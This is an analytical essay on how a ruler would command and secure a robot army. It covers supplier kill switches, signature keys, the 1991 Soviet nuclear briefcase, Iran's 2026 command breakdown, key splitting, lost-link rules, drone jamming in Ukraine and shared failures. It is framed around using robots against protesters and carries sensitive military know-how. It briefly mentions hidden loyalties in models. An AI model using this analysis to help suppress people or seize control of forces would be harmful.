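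A three-month lag hardly matters for clearing a square, since a model that could do the job in September can still do it in December. It matters more when an enemy tries to break into the robots with a better model than the one defending them. The enemy can also download the same open model and search it for weaknesses at leisure. Even though the model is public, it can still contain a secret loyalty.

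He might reasonably combine these remedies by renting the best closed model for daily planning and keeping a tested open-weight model on his own computers. If the supplier cut him off, he would lose some quality and perhaps an hour. This works only if he regularly runs the robots on the spare model, and it doesn't protect him from losing access to satellites or replacement knees for the robots.

### When the hold only deters misuse

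A supplier's ability to switch off a force can make that force more dependable. If thieves or a rebel general take the ruler's robots, he will want someone to disable them. SpaceX did something like this for Ukraine when it disabled the terminals that Russian troops were using. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that someone steals control of the robots, and that the supplier would disable them at the ruler's request in four cases out of five. The switch then has a 2.4 percent chance each year of saving him from a stolen army. If losing his own force to the supplier would be just as bad, he is better off with the switch as long as the yearly chance of the supplier using it against him is below 2.4 percent. A government might accept those odds if it is on good terms with its supplier, but would not if it expects a quarrel.

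The more common argument for such a hold is that it restrains the ruler. If a supplier would stop the robots only when they fired on peaceful people, the force would be less dependable only for a ruler who might order that. For this to work, the supplier has to announce its conditions in advance and keep to them. An elected government can plan around a published rule, unlike a message that reaches the Pentagon from somebody in the White House.

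Suppliers also have interests unrelated to misuse. Ukraine attacked refineries as part of its defence against an invasion, and Trump blamed those attacks for fuel prices that were hurting his party before an election. If this was the reason for the October limits, the limits punished a customer for fighting in a way that was inconvenient to the supplier's government.

Suppliers have some reason not to switch systems off, because they fear losing customers. In October, members of Congress from Silicon Valley wrote to the White House that foreign buyers should now conclude that American technology is unreliable at best (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). But this fear protects big customers better than small ones, and it protects nobody very well when the supplier's government considers a crisis more important than sales.

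How quickly a supplier can disable a system also matters. Withholding spare parts would hardly restrain a ruler who wants to clear one square of protesters, because the robots would finish months before they wore out. It would do far more harm to a country defending itself in a long war. Cutting a satellite link or access to a rented AI model could stop a massacre within minutes, but only if someone abroad noticed in time and wanted to stop it. The same person could disable the country's air defences just as fast.

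## Who holds the command keys, and what happens when they are lost

A ruler who builds his own robots doesn't have to fear a supplier, but he still has to authenticate his orders. He does this with *command credentials*, which are the codes, keys, devices or accounts used to verify that an order is genuine.

### How a machine recognises an order

The usual way to prove that an order is genuine is a *digital signature*. The ruler's computer generates two very large, mathematically linked numbers. He keeps one secret (the private key), and his engineers put the other (the public key) into every robot. When he writes "clear the square", his device combines the text with the private key to produce a third number, the signature, and sends it with the order. Each robot uses the public key to check that the signature fits the text. If someone changes "square" to "palace" on the way, the signature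 no longer fits. An enemy who takes a robot apart finds only the public key, and working out the private key from it should take longer than anyone can wait. Web browsers use the same method to check that they have reached a genuine site, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains.

Each order also needs a serial number or an expiry time. Otherwise an enemy could record Monday's genuine order to return to the depot and broadcast it again on Friday.

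Finally, each robot needs a list of who may give which orders. A company commander's key might only allow moving robots around one district, while the ruler's key alone allows ordering them to fire. Without such a list, a thief who stole any squad leader's key could command the whole army.

None of these checks show whether the person holding the key has any right to it, so the robots will obey anyone who captures the key. The ruler can cancel a stolen key, but that order also needs a signature, and a quick thief could cancel the ruler's key first. Designers can keep a master key in a safe for such emergencies, but the ruler then has to trust whoever guards the safe.

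False credentials fool people too. In 1906 a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on a second-hand captain's uniform, stopped some soldiers in the street in Berlin and took them to the town hall of Köpenick. They arrested the mayor for him, and he left with the town's cash. But Voigt controlled only about ten men for one afternoon, and a colonel who knew the regiment's captains would have stopped him. A thief with the ruler's key would control all 1,000 robots at once.

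### Coded locks and the two-person rule

Governments have worked on this problem longest with nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, cites a weapons designer who thought that bypassing such a lock should be extremely complex.

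Bellovin says these locks are meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure, and America's own allies. The allies were the original reason for the locks, because many of the weapons were on their territory. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, adds that planners feared Soviet-bloc troops might overrun a base before anyone could use or remove its weapons. Many senior generals nevertheless took President Kennedy's order to install the locks as a sign that he distrusted them.

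A code lock helps prevent unauthorized launches, but it also stops a crew that has not received the code from firing when it should. In 1991 American submarine missiles still had no such locks, although all Soviet long-range weapons did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). The Americans presumably trusted the crews without locks because a submarine is most likely to lose contact with Washington when Washington has just been destroyed.

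American forces also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule doesn't cover the president, who can authorise a launch alone. A robot force has no crews, so unless its designers require a second signature, only the person at the top has to agree to an order.

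### The briefcase in August 1991

On 18 August 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. He had with him the officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal from which he could authorise a launch. At 16:32 the terminal's communication links stopped working. Senior officials had begun a coup, and one of them ran the KGB, the security service that controlled the telephone lines.

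*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates what the officers later told prosecutors. A general involved in the plot told the watch commander that the lines would be down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew all about it. In Moscow, Viktor Boldyrev, the colonel responsible for the president's link, heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The relief watch learned of the coup from a transistor radio that a border guard gave them when he turned them away.

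Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, had one of the three terminals. Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had another, and Tsypkin counts him as a supporter too. The plotters' side flew the third, Gorbachev's, to Moscow on 19 August, but by then someone had erased its memory. Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president who had declared himself Gorbachev's replacement, apparently never received a terminal. At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) reported a belief that the plotters had all the launch codes, and experts thought the system was at risk because it was so centralised and automated.

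It is still unclear what the plotters could have done with the terminals. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Soviet body overseeing the defence industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, which draws on the prosecutor's findings, distinguishes codes that authorise a launch from codes that physically enable one. On this account, the generals had the enabling codes and could have launched without any briefcase. The accounts may be compatible if the rules for retaliation were looser than those for striking first. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist, told the U.S. Senate that they were.

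The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining terminals, while Moiseyev later said that he had changed the codes himself and made all three briefcases useless. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who testified alongside Pavlov, found it "unsettling" that the main obstacle had been the opposition of a few individuals.

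Blair's worry is fair, since three other commanders might have chosen differently. But the actual commanders could consider more than the signature on an order. Yanaev's hands had shaken at his press conference, parliament had not confirmed him, and Boris Yeltsin's Russian government was openly resisting. Machines programmed to accept orders from Yazov and Moiseyev would have kept accepting them during the coup.

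Gorbachev could depend on the officers less than this suggests. The men around the briefcase and their superiors in Moscow let the KGB cut off their president, and Tsypkin attributes this to decades of fear. Boldyrev did not try to reach Foros until the next morning. Sam Nunn, an American senator who visited Moscow soon afterwards, told Russia Matters that he asked Gorbachev whether he had kept full control of the arsenal during his captivity, and that Gorbachev did not answer.

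### When the keyholder dies

The coup plotters only isolated their president, but the Israeli strike of 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The country's defence minister, army chief of staff and Revolutionary Guard commander died the same day, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*.

The Guard, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles, had prepared for this. Years earlier, one of its commanders had divided its command into 31 cells that could each keep fighting if the others were destroyed. On 1 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, was "not our choice". He said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given to them in advance (Arab Times, *Iran's military units are acting independently*, 2026).

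On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian, a member of the three-man council then standing in for the supreme leader, apologised to Iran's neighbours. The council had told the armed forces to stop attacking those countries unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports that he blamed a breakdown in command and described the forces' earlier authority as a kind of "fire at will". But the missile attacks continued. According to *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (Associated Press, 2026), the Guard had answered only to Khamenei and now seemed to be picking its own targets. A day later Pezeshkian said the enemy had misinterpreted him (*Iranian president says remarks misinterpreted as Gulf strikes continue*).

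These statements call for some caution, because a minister embarrassed by an attack on a friendly mediator has a motive to blame units he cannot reach. *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine* (Aris, 2026) makes clear that the idea of a regional command striking Oman on its own is speculation by analysts. If Araghchi was telling the truth, Iran's units did well on "always", since they fought on without their ruler, but badly on "never".

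An automated force that lost its ruler would do whatever its designers had chosen beforehand. They could make the robots lock once the ruler's key stops sending signals. Nobody else could then take control of the army, but an enemy could disable all of it by killing the ruler. On the first day of a war, that might be worse for the country than losing control of some of its units.

They could instead let the robots carry on with their last instructions, as Iran's units did, but the robots would then be hard to stop. Guard commanders who saw Pezeshkian on television could at least have decided to listen to him. Robots would reject orders from a president without a valid key and keep attacking until they ran out of ammunition or power.

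The third choice is a named successor, whose key takes effect when the ruler is gone. Robots cannot easily detect that he is gone, so the designers might program them to accept the successor's key after a set period, say 72 hours, without a signed message from the ruler. In August 1991, Gorbachev's communications link was down for more than 80 hours, from the afternoon of the 18th until the small hours of the 22nd, and his legal successor was Yanaev, one of the coup plotters. Under a 72-hour rule, the robots would have started obeying the plotters on the afternoon of 21 August, when the coup was already failing. Under a 24-hour rule, they would have done so on the 19th, the day the plotters announced their takeover.

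A longer wait before command passes to the heir protects a ruler who is merely cut off, but it leaves the force without a commander for longer if he is dead. A week after Khamenei was killed, a prominent cleric was still urging his colleagues to choose a replacement, although Araghchi said on 18 March that Iran's system had "immediately provided a replacement" (Dawn (2026)). No waiting period suits both cases, because robots can't distinguish a captive ruler's silence from a dead one's. The rule also gives the heir a reason to want the ruler out of contact.

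### Splitting the key

The ruler can reduce these risks by dividing the key among several people, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The ruler draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, and gives each of three people one point on the line, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone can't work out the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that leaves no clues. In some signature schemes, each holder signs separately, so the whole key never has to exist in one place where someone could steal it.

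Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of being under someone else's control, through theft, bribery or threats, and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when the ruler needs the robots. Suppose also that these risks are independent. *Capture* means an outsider controls enough holders to give orders, and *lockout* means the ruler cannot reach enough of them.

| Who has to sign | Capture | Lockout |
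|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |

When two of three keys are required, the chance of capture is the chance that an outsider controls exactly two holders, 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, plus the chance that he controls all three, 0.05³. The chance of lockout is the same sum with 0.1 in place of 0.05 and 0.9 in place of 0.95.

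Requiring any two of three holders is better than relying on a single holder, both for preventing capture and for keeping the ruler from being locked out. Requiring all three almost rules out capture, but more than a quarter of the time the ruler could not use his own army. Accounts of the Soviet terminals differ on how many leaders had to authorise a launch. Pavlov said that all three had to, whereas *Whose Nuclear Button?* says that any one of them could. On the figures in the table, an outsider would be over 1,000 times more likely to succeed if any one leader could authorise a launch than if all three had to.

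The figures look much worse if the holders share risks. The strikes of 28 February killed the four men whom a ruler like Khamenei might most naturally have chosen as holders. Under the two-of-three rule, an extra 2 percent chance that one event kills or cuts off every holder at once raises lockout from 2.8 to 4.7 percent. An extra 2 percent chance that a single plot controls all the holders raises capture from 0.7 to 2.7 percent, or from about 0.01 to 2 percent if all three have to sign. Adding more holders then hardly helps, because no number of them can bring the risk below 2 percent.

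Russia adopted something like a two-of-three rule after the coup. Yeltsin's set of controls worked only together with the defence minister's, and a third set could replace either of them, according to Time's *Where Is the Football*. But the defence ministry usually held the third set as well. Taken literally, this means the ministry could have used the controls without Yeltsin, who needed its cooperation to use his own. Key holders protect a ruler better if they work for different organisations, live in different places and don't much like each other.

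Splitting the key also brings back some of the risk of disobedience that the ruler bought robots to escape. If he holds one of three shares, he depends on two people instead of 1,000 soldiers, and at least one of them must agree before the robots will fire on the crowd. If each has a 30 percent chance of refusing and they decide separately, both will refuse 9 percent of the time. If they talk to each other first, the figure could be closer to 30 percent.

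A dictator may well prefer to keep the whole key and accept the 5 percent risk of capture. A constitutional government could instead divide the key among the head of government, parliament and a court so that they have the power to refuse, at least for grave orders such as opening fire in a city. Smaller orders, such as moving a robot to the next street, would have to need only one signature, because collecting more would take too long.

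### When the signature itself weakens

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key. In July 2026 an AI model came closer to doing so than the experts had expected.

HAWK was one of the signature schemes that the American standards agency, NIST, was considering to resist future quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes in use today. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in the field, at a usage cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

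For the smallest version, which the designers had published as a target for attackers, the attack cut the work of finding a usable key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A large server could now do it in under four hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack produced a different key that did the same job as the owner's original secret. When Anthropic signed a message with it, the standard checking software accepted the signature. Robots that relied on this version would have obeyed a stranger who had never had access to the ruler's key.

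The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it on 29 July because the obvious fix, doubling the size of the numbers it uses, would have made it uncompetitive. NIST's review process worked, but only with help from an AI model. An army that had adopted HAWK early would have had to replace it in every robot.

The standards NIST has already adopted have held up better. In November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems related to those underlying two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a signature standard. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible, but expected it to improve (CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026)). On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained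 confident in its standards.

Older systems are a more immediate concern. The National Security Agency told the owners of American national security systems to speed up their move to the new post-quantum standards immediately. gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to a joint statement quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

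The panel also recommended combining signature schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. If the ruler's robots require two signatures of different kinds on every order, a forger has to break both schemes. Replacing a scheme is hard for an army, because robots may spend twenty years in service and some will be in storage or out of contact. The instruction to trust a new scheme also has to be signed with the old one. If the ruler waits until someone has broken the old scheme, that person can also sign an update and send it to the robots.

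## Remote control or onboard autonomy

A perfect signature doesn't help the ruler if his order never reaches the robots. How much this matters depends on whether people in a control room steer the robots by radio or each robot's own software steers it.

### Between an operator and none

A remotely controlled robot has a human operator who watches its camera feed and tells it where to go and what to do. The operator can refuse orders for the same reasons a soldier can. The robot also needs a link to the operator, which an enemy may take over or jam with radio noise.

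Fully autonomous robots need neither a remote operator nor a radio link. The ruler gives the order before they leave the depot, and they can clear a public square even if no radio in the capital works. But he may be unable to call them back or correct them. If he keeps a link open for this purpose, plotters can attack it.

Engineers have built two compromises. With *fibre-optic control*, a thin glass cable unwinds behind the machine and carries the pictures and commands, so the operator stays in charge without a radio signal that can be jammed. With *partial autonomy*, as in Ukraine's Lupynis drone, the operator chooses a target and the software completes the attack.

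The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a September 2026 test of partial autonomy. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed. The ministry says that a human still decides on every strike. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and an operator who realises in that time that the vehicle is an ambulance can stop the drone only if the link still works.

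The operator's role can also be weaker than it looks. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul*, some weapons can already run fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep a person involved. If the ruler's robots could also run autonomously and their operators refused to clear the square, he could change the policy and send the robots without them.

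### The lost-link rule

If a machine depends on a link, its designers or operators need to program a *lost-link rule* for what it does when it loses contact. When a drone made by the American company Skydio loses contact, it starts a timer and tries to reconnect. Meanwhile, it hovers if someone was flying it by hand, or continues if it was carrying out an automated task. If the timer runs out before it reconnects, it follows the return instructions the operator chose before the flight, and lands.

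Suppose the ruler's operators send all their commands to armed robots through one transmitter on a hill above the capital. Plotters could cut its power while the robots are in the square, and the robots could then stop, return to their depot, continue with their last order, or attack. The plotters could also seize the transmitter and send the robots to surround the palace, leaving the ruler to regain control by shelling it.

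| Lost-link rule | Plotters cut the transmitter | Plotters seize the transmitter, and the ruler destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Robots stand idle in the square | Robots stand idle outside the palace |
| Return | Robots go back to the depot | Robots leave the palace for the depot |
| Continue | Robots finish clearing the square, but cannot come to defend the ruler | Robots keep surrounding the palace |
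| Attack | Robots fire on the crowd | Robots fire on the palace guards |

Having the machines stop when they lose their control link is the safest rule for the crowd, and it lets the ruler halt a stolen army by cutting the link. But it also lets anyone with bolt cutters disable his whole force.

Returning has the same weakness, because whoever holds the depot gets the robots, and it also makes the robots' movements predictable. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign Secret describes how his unit uses this rule against Russian drones. Some of them, when jammed, turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. Plotters could use a similar method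 to keep the ruler's robots walking back and forth.

Continuing is the best rule if the ruler mainly wants the square empty by nightfall, but a poor one if the plotters' real target is the palace, because the robots will be elsewhere and he can't redirect them.

Robots that attack when they lose their link might deter people from touching the transmitter, but links fail for many innocent reasons. If storms and power cuts interrupt the link ten times a year and plotters cut it once in 20 years, the robots would open fire 200 times by accident for every real plot. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) instead requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended to break off or get further instructions from its operator. The directive's 2012 version explicitly required the department to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned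 machines so that they would not choose new targets after losing communications.

A ruler could also vary, by place and time, what robots do when they lose contact. Those in the square might stop after one minute, while those at the palace gate keep guarding it for a day. The plotters would then have to do more than cut one cable. But they would gain a lot from learning the settings, which his technicians must know.

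### When plotters leave the transmitter running

Lost-link rules don't take effect while plotters hold the transmitter and keep it on, because the robots are still connected. If the robots accept whatever the transmitter sends, the plotters control them.

If the robots obey only signed orders, plotters who seize the transmitter can't command them without the ruler's key. The plotters could still block his messages while keeping the radio signal strong, so his designers should make the robots treat the link as lost whenever signed messages stop arriving, regardless of the signal. Seizing the transmitter then gains the plotters no more than cutting the link, unless they have also stolen a key.

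Every command needs this protection, including routine ones. Secret's unit sends some Russian drones false commands while posing as their operator. For a time it exploited the reconnect command, which made a drone drop its controller, fail to find another, and fall to the ground.

Remote control has an advantage against plotters that full autonomy lacks. To use 1,000 remotely controlled robots, plotters need hundreds of skilled, willing operators, whereas they need only get an autonomous force to accept one order. Although the ruler resents the existing operators' ability to refuse him, they could also refuse a general trying to overthrow him, as the Soviet commanders agreed to do in August 1991 when plotters sought to use their forces.

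### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have tested these choices on a larger scale than any exercise could. Both sides relied at first on radio-controlled drones, and each learned to jam the other's. Secret compares good jamming to playing one rapper over another at the same speed, so that the listener can't make out either.

Ukrainian jamming was so effective that Russian developers turned to optical fibre and to harder-to-jam radios that pass messages between drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. Russia's large-scale adoption of fibre in 2024 took Ukraine by surprise (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026). The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says fibre-optic drones, with a range of more than 30 kilometres, helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before its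 troops withdrew in March 2025. By that September, a Russian developer was claiming that the country made over 50,000 of them a month (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia doubles fiber optic drone production*, 2025).

In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Ukraine was only "catching up". By September, 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used were fibre-optic, up from about a fifth (Vivdych (2026), *20% to 70%*). This share probably doesn't hold for the whole army, because in June the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. On 19 November an adviser to Ukraine's president said Russian forces had begun flying more cable-controlled Molniya drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

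Cables also have drawbacks. The price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500 by June, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost $350. Both armies import most of their cable from China and compete for it with the builders of AI data centres. One Ukrainian company reported a tenfold price rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*. An enemy can also follow a cable back to the operator, according to CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields*. Ukraine now puts up a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables (Radio Svoboda, October 2026).

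If 1,000 robots dragged control cables through a square, protesters could cut the cables with kitchen scissors, and the rest would probably tangle as the robots moved. Cable works much better for machines that stay in one place, such as guards at a palace gate. It also makes those machines harder to seize from a distance, because plotters have to reach the control posts.

The use of onboard guidance has also grown quickly. The Ukrainian ministry reported in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number, so the base could be small. Figures for the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone, show the scale more clearly. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of them at targets inside Russia in three months, and most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source quoted in *Ukraine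 uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

Some drones can also navigate without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that the drones' cameras scan roads, rivers and terrain, and their software compares these with stored satellite images. This makes the drones harder to misdirect, but it doesn't provide a way to recall them.

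These drones show that machines can keep fighting without a link. But a drone that flies to a fuel depot and explodes makes very few decisions, so its use doesn't show how autonomous robots would behave in a crowd.

### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with no soldiers of its own on the ground. Ground robots carried machine guns or explosives, while drones overhead dropped munitions, struck targets and sent back pictures. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Russian troops panicked. In *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) describes the attack as part of a shift in military power from citizens to the companies that make machines, and argues that draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny are "solved problems when robots predominate".

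Lyptsi is poor evidence for that conclusion, because the operation needed a lot of people. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) reports that just under 100 soldiers, including pilots, planners, logisticians and support staff, launched around 30 drones, each with its own pilot. The soldiers had a week to organise the attack and rehearsed it three times. The attack took an hour or two, and infantry then moved in to hold the ground.

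At more than three people per machine, the ruler would need over 3,000 operators, planners and mechanics to send 1,000 robots into the square. Any of them might refuse, just as the 1,000 soldiers they replaced might have.

That ratio should fall, since this was a first attempt and a larger force could share its planners and mechanics. A Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group has since had one pilot direct five bomber drones, to save manpower. At that ratio, 200 operators could run the ruler's 1,000 robots. But Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* also quotes an officer who warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots takes more people. Fibre-optic drones need people to solder fuses, check the wiring and program the detonation system. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, found that someone may also have to lead a loaded ground robot to the front on foot.

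The assault also didn't show what happens when an enemy attacks the control links. The brigade lost no drones to jamming and credited careful planning, though surprise must have helped. Its worst trouble was mud, which trapped a robot carrying explosives on the way to its target and a gun turret on the way back (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*). The planners nevertheless concluded that they needed to manage their drones' communications better.

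### Two hundred operators in a guarded hall

Even if remote control doesn't get rid of the people who can refuse, it might make them easier to keep loyal. A reader made this argument in 2016, in a comment on a post by the researcher Heather Roff on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Roff had argued that autonomous weapons would free dictators from having to pay and please the people who do their violence. The reader replied that a regime could get part of this benefit much sooner, with riot-control robots that still needed human supervision.

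The reader expected the operators to be fewer than the police they replaced, and digital records would let the regime supervise them more closely. They would not have to be willing to risk their lives, and they could sit unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could manage them. Since nobody would have to protect officers in the street, the robots could use less lethal force, which would give the protesters fewer martyrs.

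Much of this is persuasive. For the soldier in the earlier example, pay was worth $500 and punishment for refusing would be as bad as losing $20,000. If recording every command raises his chance of punishment from 50 to 90 percent, pay and fear together outweigh a moral cost of up to $18,500, instead of $10,500. The moral cost may also be lower, because pushing someone back with a robot's shield is easier to live with than shooting them.

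But the features that make operators easy to guard also make it easier for them to organise. All 200 operators in a control hall can see the first person who takes off a headset, whereas soldiers posted in separate streets may never see a comrade refuse. If most of the operators stop work together, recordings will show the ruler whom to jail, but jailing them will leave his robots without operators.

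A ruler may struggle to replace his remote operators. Russia tried to recruit students as drone operators and reached only 16 percent of its target in four months, a Ukrainian drone expert told the Kyiv Independent. Those students feared that the army would send them into infantry assaults. Operators in a guarded hall in the capital would not face that risk, so the ruler might find recruits more easily, but he still couldn't train 200 of them during an afternoon of protests.

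An enemy can also stop remotely controlled robots by killing their operators. Ukraine has run a campaign to kill the drone operators of Rubikon, a leading Russian unit, since at least August 2025, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's intermediate range strike campaign and new mechanized attacks* calls it effective. Rubikon's operators work within reach of the front, so the ruler's operators would be safer from a domestic crowd than from a foreign air force. But if everyone who steers the 1,000 robots is in the same hall, one missile or one bomb in a bag could stop them all. He could spread the operators over ten sites to protect them better against a strike, but he would then need ten sets of loyal guards.

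The guards may be the weakest part of the plan. If 20 of them watch the 200 operators, a rival paying $20,000 per person could bribe them all for $400,000, while bribing an army of 1,000 would cost $20 million. He may need to bribe only the guards on the night shift. They could then threaten the operators for him as easily as they did for the ruler.

The reader's argument is therefore strongest when the threat is reluctance by individual operators, and much weaker when it is a plot by someone who can reach the guards.

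### Choosing by the threat

If the ruler most fears that people will refuse to act against the crowd, autonomy serves him best, provided the robots' training was sound. Autonomy is also the best protection against jamming, though control by cable works equally well for robots that don't have to move far.

A ruler who most fears that someone will steal his army has reason to keep human operators, signed orders and a rule that makes the robots stop when they lose contact. He would also want operators if he doubted the machines' judgement, since a person who can see the crowd may notice a mistake in time.

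Whether remote control or autonomy is better for the ruler depends on how bad each failure would be. Suppose the operators have a 5 percent chance of refusing in a crisis and the link independently has a 10 percent chance of failing. A remotely controlled force then fails to act 14.5 percent of the time. Suppose an autonomous force always acts, but has a 3 percent chance of doing something that the ruler urgently needs to stop and can't. He is better off with autonomy unless being unable to stop the force is nearly five times as bad for him as the force failing to act. It easily could be in the square, if robots that he can't recall kill people who were already leaving.

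The ruler can use remote control for some robots and onboard autonomy for others. A Russian security source quoted by Rozouvan said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly to their targets on their own, but a person still actively controls some of those sent against the most valuable targets. The ruler might likewise let robots patrol empty streets on their own, assign an operator to each group in the square, and control the ones outside his bedroom by cable.

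## Shared faults and single points of failure

A force that mixes remote control with onboard autonomy can still suffer a *common-mode failure*, in which many units fail at once from a shared cause, such as the same faulty camera software in every robot. A *single point of failure* is a different weakness, in which the entire force depends on one component or person.

A force can have shared faults without a single point of failure, or the reverse. If 1,000 identical robots patrol without a headquarters, no enemy can take them all by capturing one computer. But if snow disrupts one robot's camera, it will probably disrupt the other 999. If the ruler buys robots of 1,000 different designs and sends all their orders from one computer, snow will stop only some of them, but anyone who takes over that computer will control them all.

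### What sharing does to the risk

Suppose each of the 1,000 robots has a 1 percent chance of failing on any day the ruler sends it into the square. If the robots fail independently, about ten fail each day. The chance that more than 30 fail on a given day is below one in ten million, and the chance that all of them fail is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If all the failures come from one shared flaw instead, all 1,000 robots fail together on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

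The average is ten failures a day either way. The ruler would hardly notice if ten robots failed, but he could fall from power on a day when 1,000 did.

Real machines have both individual and shared faults. Suppose each robot has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day, and a tenth of that risk is shared. Each day there is then a 0.1 percent chance that one flaw stops every robot. On all other days, each robot has about a 0.9 percent chance of failing independently.

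| Part of the failure probability that is shared | Average failures a day | Chance that more than 30 fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| A tenth | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 10 | 1 in 100 |

Even a small shared risk of failure accounts for nearly all the danger. If engineers removed every individual fault but left the shared one, the ruler would lose nine fewer robots a day but would be just as likely to lose all 1,000.

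He would also struggle to discover the shared flaw. On most days he would see about nine failures instead of ten, and even after a year of daily use, he would have a 69 percent chance of never having seen all the robots fail together. Owning 1,000 robots doesn't speed up the test, because they all face the same weather, crowd and software update on the same day. To be 95 percent confident that they fail together on fewer than one day in 1,000, he would need about 3,000 days without such a failure, or more than eight years. Simulations are quicker, but they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

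A shared flaw also changes the risk that robots open fire without orders. At the earlier rate of one chance in 100,000 per robot per day, 1,000 robots would produce three or four separate shootings a year. If a single flaw causes all the shootings, the chance of any shooting in a given year falls to about 1 in 270, but all 1,000 robots would open fire on the same day.

### A power cut and a bad update

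No army has 1,000 identical robots on the streets, but taxi companies have similar fleets. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing.

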